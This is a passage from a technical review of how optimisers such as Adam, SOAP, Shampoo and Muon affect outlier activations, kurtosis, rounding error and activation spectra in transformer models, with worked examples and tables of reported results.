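which is the step SGD would have taken anyway. Adam divides each coordinate by its own typical gradient size, and this division does not commute with a rotation.

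Take the gradient $g = (1, 0.1)$. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so its direction, leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, is $(1, 1)$. Now use the matrix

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which also preserves lengths and angles. The gradient becomes about $(0.78, 0.64)$, its signs are again $(1,1)$, and transforming back gives $(1.41, 0)$. The same gradient has now produced a different change to the weights.

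This calculation shows that Adam depends on the axes, but it doesn't explain why a few units grow so large. In the original coordinates, Adam's first step evened out the two components. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the largest weights in their models were the ones acting on the outlier coordinates, and inferred that Adam had given these weights unusually large updates. Their inference describes the growth but doesn't explain what starts it.

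He and colleagues looked for an explanation in the size of the steps, and followed the fourth powers that make up the numerator of kurtosis. If a training step changes an activation from $x$ to $x+\delta$, then

$$(x+\delta)^4 = x^4 + 4x^3\delta + 6x^2\delta^2 + 4x\delta^3 + \delta^4 .$$

The term in $\delta$ can be positive or negative, but the term in $\delta^2$ never reduces the total. The $\delta^2$ term is negligible for very small steps but can raise the fourth powers when steps are larger, and kurtosis rises if they grow faster than the denominator. In a standard transformer trained without momentum, He and colleagues found that the corresponding term for a whole layer produced most of the increase. A smaller learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP all reduced it.

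But with the usual momentum of 0.9, the term in $\delta$ dominated. The calculation therefore gives a consistent account of the runs without momentum, but not yet of Adam as people normally use it.

### Changing one part of training at a time

If Adam causes outliers by treating each weight separately, then rotating the gradients should reduce them. OrthoAdam uses a fixed random rotation for each set of weights. It rotates the gradient, computes Adam's running averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back, so the optimiser no longer gives the model's own coordinates a special role. In the GPT-2 comparison, kurtosis fell from 140.0 to 3.0, while perplexity rose only from 26.6 to 26.8.

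That result depended on the architecture, and rotating the gradients was not enough to prevent large values. When Kaul and colleagues restored standard softmax, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323.0. When they kept softmax-1 but gave each coordinate its own learned scale in the normalisation step, it was 380.9, compared with 230.4 for Adam in the same architecture. Each of these scales applies to a single coordinate, so they could preserve a special role for individual coordinates.

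Raising $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of Adam's step, is a more gradual way to test the effect of scaling weights separately, because it weakens that scaling for weights with small gradients. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the step is roughly $\hat m/\epsilon$, which is SGD with momentum apart from a constant factor. In language models with 130 million parameters, He and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ steadily lowered kurtosis, and values below $3\times10^{-4}$ made no noticeable difference to training speed. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned considerably more slowly.

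Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also reduced kurtosis in the smaller models, without slowing them down.

SOAP is the most informative intervention, because it rotates Adam's coordinates and also trains slightly faster per step. He and colleagues compared it with AdamW in three versions of a 125-million-parameter language model. Pre-LN, the common design, normalises the input to each part of a block. Gated attention lets each head reduce its own output. The Outlier Protected block drops the usual normalisation layers, shrinks what each block adds to the residual stream, and keeps the attention weights from concentrating on single tokens. The table gives the kurtosis after training, averaged over layers. Each AdamW row includes the changes in the rows above it.

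| Optimiser settings | Pre-LN | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP, original $\epsilon$ | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

SOAP is best compared with the row with the higher learning rate, since their other settings are the same. In the Pre-LN model, SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80, so the lower kurtosis doesn't reflect poorer learning. With gated attention, SOAP did no better than a larger $\epsilon$.

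The table's columns show that a single kurtosis measurement is ambiguous. A value of about 5 could come from SOAP in a Pre-LN model, from AdamW with gated attention, or from AdamW in an Outlier Protected model. The gap between architectures remains at larger scale. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in a standard model but peaked below 10 in the Outlier Protected model, which reached a similar loss.

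Unlike Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, He and colleagues attribute outliers partly to normalisation. They also found outliers in models whose normalisation had no learned parameters, but removing the normalisation layers greatly reduced the outliers, even under Adam. They attribute the extreme cases to Adam-like optimisers combined with the usual placement of normalisation. Dong and colleagues trace outliers to further parts of the architecture, including SwiGLU, a common nonlinear function that multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so its output can grow with the input's square.

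### Kurtosis and the similarity of inputs

He and colleagues also connect outlier units to a different property of a layer, namely how similarly it represents different inputs. The connection starts from an exact identity. Let $X$ be a layer's table of activations, with $n$ inputs and $d$ units, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Two matrices summarise it:

$$\Sigma_F = X^\top X, \qquad \Sigma_I = XX^\top .$$

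The first compares every pair of units, and the second compares every pair of inputs. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same total, because

$$\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X X^\top X) = \operatorname{Tr}(XX^\top XX^\top).$$

The diagonal entry of $\Sigma_F$ for unit $j$ is $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the unit's root mean square activation. The squares of these diagonal entries add up to $n^2\sum_j s_j^4$, which equals $n^2d$ times the uncentred kurtosis. Separating the diagonal from the rest gives

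$$n^2 d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}(\Sigma_F)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(\Sigma_I)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

If a layer represents all inputs in nearly the same way, the right-hand side is large, so at least one term on the left must be large too. He and colleagues argue that this tends to raise the kurtosis. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, because the second term on the left, the correlations between units, could grow instead.

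Two small tables show the gap. Each has two inputs and two units:

$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\\sqrt2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both $X_1$ and $X_2$, the layer gives the same response to the two inputs, and the right-hand side is 16. In $X_1$ only one unit is active, so the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two units, and the second term is zero. In $X_2$ the units are equally active, so the kurtosis is 1, the minimum, and the correlation between units contributes the remaining 8.

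The identity does imply a strict limit in the other direction. If all input vectors have the same length, and $\overline{c^2}$ is the average squared cosine between different inputs, then

$$\text{Kurt}(X) \le d\left(\frac1n + \left(1-\frac1n\right)\overline{c^2}\right).$$

For a layer of 768 units and a large probe set, the kurtosis can be at most about 8 if every pair of representations has a cosine similarity of 0.1, but almost 500 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. Extreme outlier units can therefore occur only when the representations are similar, although similar representations don't always produce them.

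Under Adam, extreme kurtosis and similar inputs tended to occur together. In a Pre-LN model with 1.2 billion parameters, the same layer had the most extreme kurtosis, which peaked above 1,000, and the most similar inputs, whose average correlation peaked above 0.8. The two peaks came at similar training steps.

SOAP did not follow this pattern. In 130-million-parameter models, SOAP and a Shampoo-like optimiser produced more similar representations but lower kurtosis than their unrotated counterparts. The extra similarity appeared as correlation between units, as in $X_2$. This suggests that measuring similarity and kurtosis together would be a better test than measuring kurtosis alone. High similarity with low kurtosis could indicate an optimiser that works in rotated coordinates, but little can be inferred about the optimiser when both are low. So far the evidence comes from small models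 of one design, and nobody has tried the combined test on runs with an unknown optimiser.

### Six tuned optimisers at the same loss

The experiments of He and colleagues suggest that non-diagonal optimisers such as SOAP and Shampoo, which do not scale each weight separately, lead to fewer outliers and that fewer outliers make a network easier to round. Vlassis and colleagues found a less orderly picture in their comparison of six optimisers at equal loss. They tuned AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD and Scion separately, trying eight learning rates for each at most model sizes. (PSGD rescales gradients with learned matrices, and Scion flattens singular values much as Muon does.)

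Neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after rounding across the six optimisers at 760 million parameters. After rounding to 4 bits, the largest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, had average accuracies of 63.9 per cent for Shampoo, 62.5 for AdamW and 47.8 for Muon. Shampoo gave the highest max-to-median ratio and Muon the lowest, so Muon's models should have kept the most accuracy if outliers determined the damage from rounding.

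Shampoo had the best accuracy after rounding at every size above 125 million parameters, but at 760 million it led AdamW by only 0.04 percentage points. At 500 million it had the highest accuracy of the six optimisers but also the worst test loss. Muon's poor result is clearer, because its accuracy after rounding was far below that of AdamW and Shampoo at the three largest sizes.

To explain the mismatch, Vlassis and colleagues followed the rounding error through the network. Let $R_\ell$ be the squared relative error in the activations after step $\ell$. They split it exactly into three parts,

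$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell ,$$

where $A_\ell$ is error inherited from earlier steps, $B_\ell$ is new error from rounding at this step, and $C_\ell$ is the interaction between them. The max-to-median ratio can at best predict $B_\ell$. In nearly all cases the inherited part was far larger.

How much each step amplifies earlier error therefore matters more than the outliers in any one layer. The gain, $G_\ell = A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$, measures this amplification. If every step had a gain of 1.2, twenty steps would multiply an initial squared error by about 38, whereas a gain of 1 would leave it unchanged. Models trained with Muon had the highest gain in their linear layers, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. The error at the end of the network correlated strongly with accuracy after rounding, but this is less impressive because computing the error requires running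 the rounded network and comparing it with the original.

These findings concern predicting rounding damage, not identifying an optimiser. Even if the ratio does not predict that damage, it could still help to distinguish Muon from Shampoo among runs with similarly tuned learning rates.

The He and Vlassis studies also disagree less about rounding than it first appears. He and colleagues rounded to 8 bits and varied the architecture and Adam's settings as well as the optimiser, which gave kurtosis values from 1.2 to 61.4. Models with low kurtosis had small rounding errors, and those with high kurtosis had large ones. Among the high-kurtosis Pre-LN models, however, the error did not consistently rise with kurtosis. The model with a kurtosis of 43.6 had a perplexity of 216.2 after rounding, while the one with 61.4 had 59.0. These perplexities also varied widely between repeated measurements.

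One apparent confirmation of Muon's advantage under rounding was an error. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, originally reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy than those fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. They later explained in a correction notice that the training software had silently replaced both optimisers with AdamW. The differences were therefore between runs with the same optimiser, and repeated rounding of a single model could change its scores by several points.

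### The disagreement about Shampoo

He and colleagues found that the Shampoo-like optimiser reduced outliers compared with its unrotated counterpart. But Vlassis and colleagues found that Shampoo produced the highest max-to-median ratio of all the optimisers they tested, including AdamW. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

The two studies used similar but not identical optimisers. He and colleagues ran AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in the rotated coordinates that Shampoo's matrices define, which is close to one form of Shampoo but not the same. Vlassis and colleagues list a running average of each weight's squared gradients among the things their version of Shampoo stores in memory. The original 2018 method does not keep this average. It may restore some separate scaling for each weight, depending on how the software uses it.

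The two studies also measured different parts of the network. He and colleagues recorded the residual stream throughout, and in their AdamW models the most extreme kurtosis rarely occurred in the final layers, where even the Outlier Protected and standard designs had similar values. Vlassis and colleagues measured only the output of the last block. If that output mainly reflects the demands of predicting the next token, it could be a poor guide to an optimiser's effects elsewhere in the network. However, Dong and colleagues found that the largest values in their models were often in the last four layers, so the last block does not always differ from earlier ones in the same way.

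Architecture could narrow the gap between optimisers. Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo2 design, which normalises the queries and keys that attention uses to compute its weights. When He and colleagues added this normalisation to a 130-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, peak kurtosis fell from 46.4 to 12.7. AdamW may therefore have produced few outliers in the OLMo2 model, leaving Shampoo little room for improvement. This would account for a small difference between the two optimisers, but wouldn't by itself explain a higher value for Shampoo than for AdamW.

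The learning rates differed too. Vlassis and colleagues tuned the rate for each optimiser, whereas He and colleagues used a maximum rate of 0.001 for all four optimisers in their main comparison. If tuning gave Shampoo a relatively aggressive rate, that would raise its ratio. Comparing the raw rates can't show whether this happened, because the same learning rate produces steps of different sizes under different optimisers.

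The version of Shampoo and where the activations were measured seem the most likely explanations, since either could reverse the ranking, but no experiment has varied them separately. That would require training one architecture with both versions over a range of learning rates and recording both statistics after every block.

### Whether outlier units do useful work

If Adam produces outlier units as a by-product, removing them should cost nothing. Qiu and colleagues argue that they have a function. Modern transformers often use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_i$:

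$$y_i = \gamma_i \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2}} .$$

The root mean square of the vector $(10, 1, 1, 1)$ is 5.07, so dividing by it shrinks each of the small coordinates to about 0.20. If the first coordinate were also 1, the others would stay at 1. A network can therefore use one large coordinate to shrink all the others. If the large coordinate's $\gamma_i$ is 0.01, it contributes only about 0.02 to the result.

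The learned weights fit this description. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, most values of $\gamma_i$ stayed near 1, but the weight for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. They also tried to remove the outliers from a 2-billion-parameter model by limiting its activations. A limit of 100 made training fail. With a limit of 1,000, training finished with a loss of 1.970 instead of 1.964. In a model whose gated attention had already reduced the massive activations, a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the harm therefore came from disturbing attention, and the evidence that outlier units themselves are useful comes from a much smaller difference in loss.

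The researchers then added a gate after each normalisation step to give the network another way to rescale its activations. The gate multiplied every coordinate by a number between 0 and 1 that depended on the input. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved from 1.957 to 1.951. This supports the idea that the network had used outliers for rescaling, and shows that a network doesn't need outliers that large.

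Another variant multiplied each coordinate by a learned weight before normalisation. These weights enlarged selected values only at that point, and the largest activation in the residual stream fell to 640. Recordings of the residual stream would show weaker outliers in this model, even though the normalisation step still received large values.

*S²D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) also supports the by-product view. It compared three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in those trained more extensively. It traced many of the largest activations to the dominant singular values of the preceding weight matrix. In the fifth layer, the top three singular values accounted for 14 per cent of the largest activation's magnitude in CLIP, 89 per cent in SigLIP and 95 per cent in SigLIP2. In the first layer, the share was below 10 per cent in all three.

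Growth with training is consistent with both views, because a useful feature could also grow. The three encoders also differ in their data and training objectives. Stronger evidence comes from Chavan and colleagues, who shrank the dominant singular values during fine-tuning, which reduced the outliers while preserving accuracy.

The optimiser experiments test more directly whether good performance requires a few units to have much larger activations than the rest. Qiu and colleagues varied the architecture but did not compare optimisers. Kaul and colleagues obtained nearly the same perplexity with OrthoAdam as with Adam, and He and colleagues obtained a better one with SOAP. Outliers were far weaker with both OrthoAdam and SOAP, so good performance doesn't require them.

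A network with no single very large activation may still need another way to rescale its activations. RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the length of the vector. Rotating $(10,1,1,1)$ to $(6.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5)$, for example, lowers its kurtosis but leaves the divisor at 5.07. A network could therefore rescale its activations with a large component spread over many units, which kurtosis would miss. Two results are consistent with this: units are strongly correlated under SOAP, and OrthoAdam's largest activation was more than three times that of plain SGD, although both had a kurtosis of about 3. On this reading, the large component serves to rescale activations, and Adam's bias towards the network's own axes concentrates it in a single unit. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for example by removing the shared component from a network trained with SOAP.

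Outliers that arise under one optimiser can also persist after a switch to another. Chavan and colleagues used Muon to fine-tune a SigLIP2 model that had been pre-trained with AdamW, and large outliers remained. High kurtosis in a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect its pre-training, and determining when the outliers arose would require recordings from both stages.

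## How many directions a layer uses under different optimisers

The activation spectrum shows how a layer's variation is divided among directions, which need not line up with single units. Unlike kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio, it does not depend on the choice of axes. Several groups have compared spectra across optimisers, and most found that hidden activity varies along more directions under Muon than under Adam.

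### From covariance to spectrum

Start with a table of activations for $n$ inputs and $d$ units, and subtract each unit's mean over the inputs. If $X$ is the centred table, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac1n X^\top X .$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries show how pairs of units vary together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The activation spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Four inputs and four units might give

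$$X = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&0\\-2&1&-1&0\\2&-1&-1&0\\-2&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1 and 0. In this table the directions happen to coincide with units. The fourth unit does not vary. Before centring, it could have had an activation of 1,000 on every input, which would make it an extreme outlier unit with no effect on the spectrum.

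### Several ways to count directions

A layer with $d$ equal eigenvalues uses $d$ directions, and a layer with a single nonzero eigenvalue uses one. Between these extremes, the count depends on how much the small eigenvalues matter. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of $X$, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and let $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. Three common measures are

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\|X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1},$$

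$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm $\|X\|_2$ is the largest singular value. In the example, the participation ratio is $36/18 = 2$ and the stable rank is $6/4 = 1.5$. The singular values are in the proportions 2, 1, 1 and 0, so their shares of their sum are $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/4$ and 0, and the effective rank is 2.83.

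The stable rank is lowest because it divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the large ones have most of the influence. The effective rank uses their square roots, which makes the small ones count for more.

Spectral entropy uses the shares of variance, $q_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i\ln q_i .$$

It ranges from 0 to $\ln d$ and is 0.87 in the example.

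Papers also use the name "effective rank" for three different quantities. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) uses the formula above to classify runs by how their rank changes over training. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $e^H$, which is 2.38 in the example. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) uses $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which is 2.67 in the same example.

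Most of these measures belong to a single family, the Rényi effective ranks, which *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) uses to compare optimisers:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i q_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the participation ratio, and $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives the quantity that Beneventano and colleagues use. The formula approaches $e^H$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the stable rank as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Small eigenvalues have less weight as $\alpha$ rises.

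The choice matters most when a spectrum has a long tail. The table compares the worked example with a layer of 201 units that has one eigenvalue of 4 and two hundred of 0.01. Both have a total variance of 6.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 0 | One of 4, two hundred of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| $e^H$ | 2.4 | 11 |
| $(\sum\sigma_i)^2/\sum\sigma_i^2$ | 2.7 | 81 |
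| Effective rank from $p_i$ | 2.8 | 168 |

Two papers could therefore report "effective ranks" of 11 and 168 for the same layer. Measures that count the tail of small eigenvalues also need many inputs, because the covariance matrix of a centred table with $n$ rows has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. With a probe set of 300 inputs, one can measure at most 299 directions in a layer of 768 units.

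Early enrichment measures how front-loaded the spectrum is. It compares the variance in the top $k$ directions with the share that a flat spectrum would put there, and averages over $k$:

$$\text{EEE} = \frac2d\sum_{k=1}^d\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k q_i - \frac kd\Big).$$

A flat spectrum scores 0, and a wide layer with all its variance in one direction scores nearly 1. In the example, the cumulative shares are 0.67, 0.83, 1 and 1, compared with 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a flat spectrum, so the score is 0.5.

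Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two spectra. If their shares are $q_i$ and $r_i$, with averages $m_i = (q_i+r_i)/2$, then

$$\text{JS} = \frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{m_i}.$$

It is 0 for identical spectra and is at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Because it uses only the sorted shares, it is also 0 if the variance moves to entirely different directions but divides among them in the same proportions.

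### Variance before and after a nonlinear function

The feed-forward network in each transformer block expands the vector from the residual stream into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) recorded the hidden layer's values before and after the nonlinear function (the pre-activations and activations). At each recording, they pooled every token in the batch, computed a covariance matrix for each set of values, and summarised each matrix's eigenvalues by their spectral entropy, participation ratio and early enrichment. They also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two spectra. For a GPT-2 model with 3,072 hidden units per layer, each recording took 14.4 seconds, and recording every 1,000 steps added 1.3 per cent to the training time.

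Most of the experiments used GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. Others used LLaMA-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text, and MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-100. The LLaMA-style models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the layer's input. Their "before" spectrum comes from only one of these projections, so the measured change includes the effect of the multiplication.

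A nonlinear function can create variation in new directions. Suppose two units have pre-activations $z$ and $-z$, and $z$ is −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs. All the variation lies along one line, so the participation ratio is 1. ReLU turns the three pairs into $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which do not lie on a line. The eigenvalues become $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac19$, and the participation ratio rises to 1.6. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the spectra before and after ReLU is about 0.10.

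Jha and Reagen found the same pattern in standard GPT-2 models throughout training. Spectral entropy and participation ratio were higher after the nonlinear function than before it, and early enrichment was lower. The measures levelled off sooner with ReLU than with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With GELU, the participation ratio rose more slowly but ended higher, and perplexity was slightly better (2.71 versus 2.77).

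Jha and Reagen describe the nonlinear function as "reinjecting" variance into inactive directions. Their measurements support a slightly weaker claim, that variance is spread more evenly across directions after the function is applied. They computed only the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors, so their records do not show which directions gained variance.

Removing the normalisation layers made GELU and ReLU behave very differently. With GELU, the early layers had early enrichment near 1 and divergence near 0, which means variance stayed in a few directions and the function hardly changed the spectrum. In the first two layers, applying ReLU increased the participation ratio by a factor of roughly 20 to 300. Perplexity was 3.22 with GELU and 2.99 with ReLU.

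### AdamW, Muon and Dion

To compare optimisers, Jha and Reagen used AdamW, Muon and Dion to train GPT-2 models with 160 and 350 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Dion is a relative of Muon designed for training across many processors, and like Muon it evens out the singular values of its updates.

Under AdamW, the pre-activations of the early layers varied along few directions. The nonlinear function then raised the participation ratio by a large factor, and the divergence was high, but the early and middle layers still used fewer directions afterwards than under Muon or Dion. Muon gave the highest participation ratio before the function in almost every layer, and the smallest changes across it. After the function, its spectra were the least front-loaded, and its participation ratio was highest in the middle layers. Dion mostly fell between the two, although in a few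 early layers of the smaller model its participation ratio grew by as large a factor as AdamW's.

Perplexity followed the same order in all three settings:

| Optimiser | 350M, 512-token context | 160M, 512-token context | 160M, 1,024-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 33.24 | 39.26 | 34.33 |
| Dion | 27.68 | 33.60 | 29.34 |
| Muon | 25.68 | 30.95 | 27.09 |

With the longer context, early layers trained with AdamW and Dion narrowed to, if anything, even fewer directions, while Muon's pre-activations still used many.

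These models differ in loss, unlike those that Vlassis and colleagues compared. At 350 million parameters, the loss calculated from perplexity is 0.26 higher for AdamW than for Muon. Since the participation ratio generally rises as the loss falls, the AdamW model having learned less by the end of training could explain part of the gap. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the early layers under AdamW lost directions rather than gaining them slowly. The learning rates are another possible cause. Jha and Reagen took their settings from the paper that introduced Dion and did not vary them to see how the spectra changed.

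### Repair and refinement

Jha and Reagen interpret the contrast as a difference in the nonlinear function's role. They argue that under AdamW it has to "repair" a collapsed spectrum and recovers only part of what was lost, while under Muon the spectrum is already broad and the function only "refines" it. For example, a layer whose count rises tenfold, from 20 directions to 200, would still end with a third as many directions as one whose count only doubles, from 300 to 600.

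The description fits the records, but much of the contrast follows from how many directions the pre-activations already use. In the two-unit example, ReLU raised the participation ratio from 1 to 1.6. If the pre-activations instead take all four combinations of 1 and −1, they use both directions equally, and the participation ratio is 2 both before and after ReLU. The size of the "repair" therefore depends on the pre-activations, so a large factor under AdamW need not mean that the network has learned to use its nonlinear function differently. The more informative finding is that the pre-activations use fewer directions under AdamW.

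### Other networks and other causes

Ruan and colleagues measured the outputs of whole blocks rather than the hidden layers inside the feed-forward networks. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and averaged over three random seeds. The table shows the effective rank ($e^H$) averaged over 12 layers for a GPT-2 model and ViT-S, an image transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Optimiser | GPT-2 | ViT-S |
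|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.12 | 1.86 |
| SGD | – | 3.39 |
| Muon | 16.00 | 6.88 |

Muon therefore led in both language and vision, although SGD had a higher effective rank in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. The calculation does not subtract the mean over inputs, so a large average activation counts as a direction. This may help explain values as low as 1.86, and it means the figures are not comparable with those of Jha and Reagen. Ruan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified one-layer classifier, Muon produces outputs of higher effective rank than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss, so the difference there does not arise because one optimiser has learned more.

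The effect also appears outside ordinary transformers. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in networks with built-in geometric symmetries, trained to classify three-dimensional shapes. In the network with the clearest effect, the effective rank of the final layer's activations was about twice as high under Muon as under Adam.

The size of the difference between optimisers depends on where in a layer one records. In a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* found that optimisers differed most before the nonlinear function, and that their ranking could change after it. Someone trying to identify an optimiser should therefore record both the pre-activations and the activations.

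The spectrum also depends on batch size and architecture. *Spectral Lens* (2026) found that batch size changes activation spectra under Adam, and changes them more under Muon. The placement of normalisation layers can matter as much as the optimiser. In GPT-2 models with 3,072 hidden units per layer, Jha and Reagen found a median participation ratio of 1,002 when normalisation came before each part of a block and 240 when it came after. Optimisers related to Adam also differ from one another, with AdaFactor consistently giving a higher participation ratio than AdamW after the nonlinear function. A high participation ratio is weak evidence that a network was trained with Muon unless the architecture, batch size and list of possible optimisers are known.

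### Whether more directions lower the loss

Jha and Reagen suggest that Muon performs better because it makes good use of the middle layers' directions. Their optimiser experiment can't establish this. Changing the optimiser changed the spectrum and the perplexity, which is good evidence that the optimiser affects both. But Muon could lower the perplexity in some other way and broaden the spectrum as a side effect.

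They also report that, within single runs of GPT-2, the participation ratio before the nonlinear function had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss at every layer width they tried. But any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. After the function, the correlation in the standard GPT-2 model was −0.94 when they used every token but only −0.24 when they used half of them.

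Across eight models of different widths, the final participation ratio after GELU had a correlation of almost exactly −1 with perplexity. Width alone could explain this, since a wider layer has more possible directions and more parameters. The median participation ratio fell as a share of the layer's width, from 38 per cent in the narrowest model to 30 per cent in the widest.

A better test changes the spectrum without changing the optimiser. Jha and Reagen came close by constraining the feed-forward weights of a GPT-2 model without normalisation layers. Limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value gave a participation ratio of about 200 after the nonlinear function and lowered perplexity from the unconstrained model's 3.08 to 3.00. Fixing the length of the weight vectors gave a participation ratio above 600, but perplexity rose to 3.12. They attribute the poor result to variance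 that was still concentrated in the leading directions, even though many directions were active. If they are right, the participation ratio alone does not determine performance.

The results from image networks are also mixed. In MLP-Mixer, SGD gave a higher participation ratio than Adam and better accuracy (68.07 per cent, compared with 66.96). In Ruan and colleagues' ViT-S models, SGD also gave a higher effective rank than Adam, but the model trained with Adam did better on corrupted images and transferred better to new tasks. In another MLP-Mixer experiment, Jha and Reagen varied the nonlinear functions. They describe the variant with the flattest spectrum as the most accurate, but in their results it reached 66.99 per cent and a different variant reached 67.86 per cent.

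### Flat spectra in the weights

Many studies of Muon measure the singular values of weight matrices instead of activations. The two are related but not interchangeable, because a layer with weight matrix $W$ and input covariance $\Sigma_x$ has pre-activation covariance $W\Sigma_xW^\top$. Even if the singular values of $W$ are all equal, the pre-activations have a participation ratio of 1 when the inputs vary along only one direction.

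Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flatter weight spectra under Muon than under Adam from the start of training, across ten random seeds, in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They also trained a 160-million-parameter language model with Muon on some parts and Adam on the rest. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. It was 3.89 when only attention's query and key matrices used Muon, and 3.59 when only the other attention matrices and the feed-forward network did.

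Muon also flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices, so a flatter spectrum does not help every weight matrix equally. The experiment shows where Muon helps, but because it changes the whole optimiser, it cannot isolate the effect of a flatter spectrum.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) concludes that a flat weight spectrum does not drive the loss, because AdamW's weight matrices lose rank and the model still performs well. It attributes AdamW's slower start to its low-rank steps. AdamW needs many steps to build a weight matrix that uses all its directions, while Muon can do so in one.

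Muon's updates may not need equal singular values. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) replaced them with random ones and found that training worked just as well. It attributes performance to suitable step sizes and to how well each step follows the gradient of the current batch. This result is evidence against the simple explanation that Muon works because every step is equally large in every direction. However, it concerns updates rather than activations, and updates with random singular values could still produce broad activation spectra.

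### Language and vision

Beneventano and colleagues tested whether keeping many directions in the weights accompanies better performance on different kinds of data. They used AdamW and Muon to train a small language model on Shakespeare and a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and training budget for both optimisers and three seeds for each. In the language model, the stable rank of the weights collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. In the image model, the stable rank stayed high under both optimisers, and AdamW performed better.

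The results suggest that equal-sized updates help when a task needs many directions, and can be unnecessary or harmful when it needs few or when the directions are already well balanced. The models differed in architecture and objective as well as in the type of data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of data type. It also did not measure the rank of the activations.

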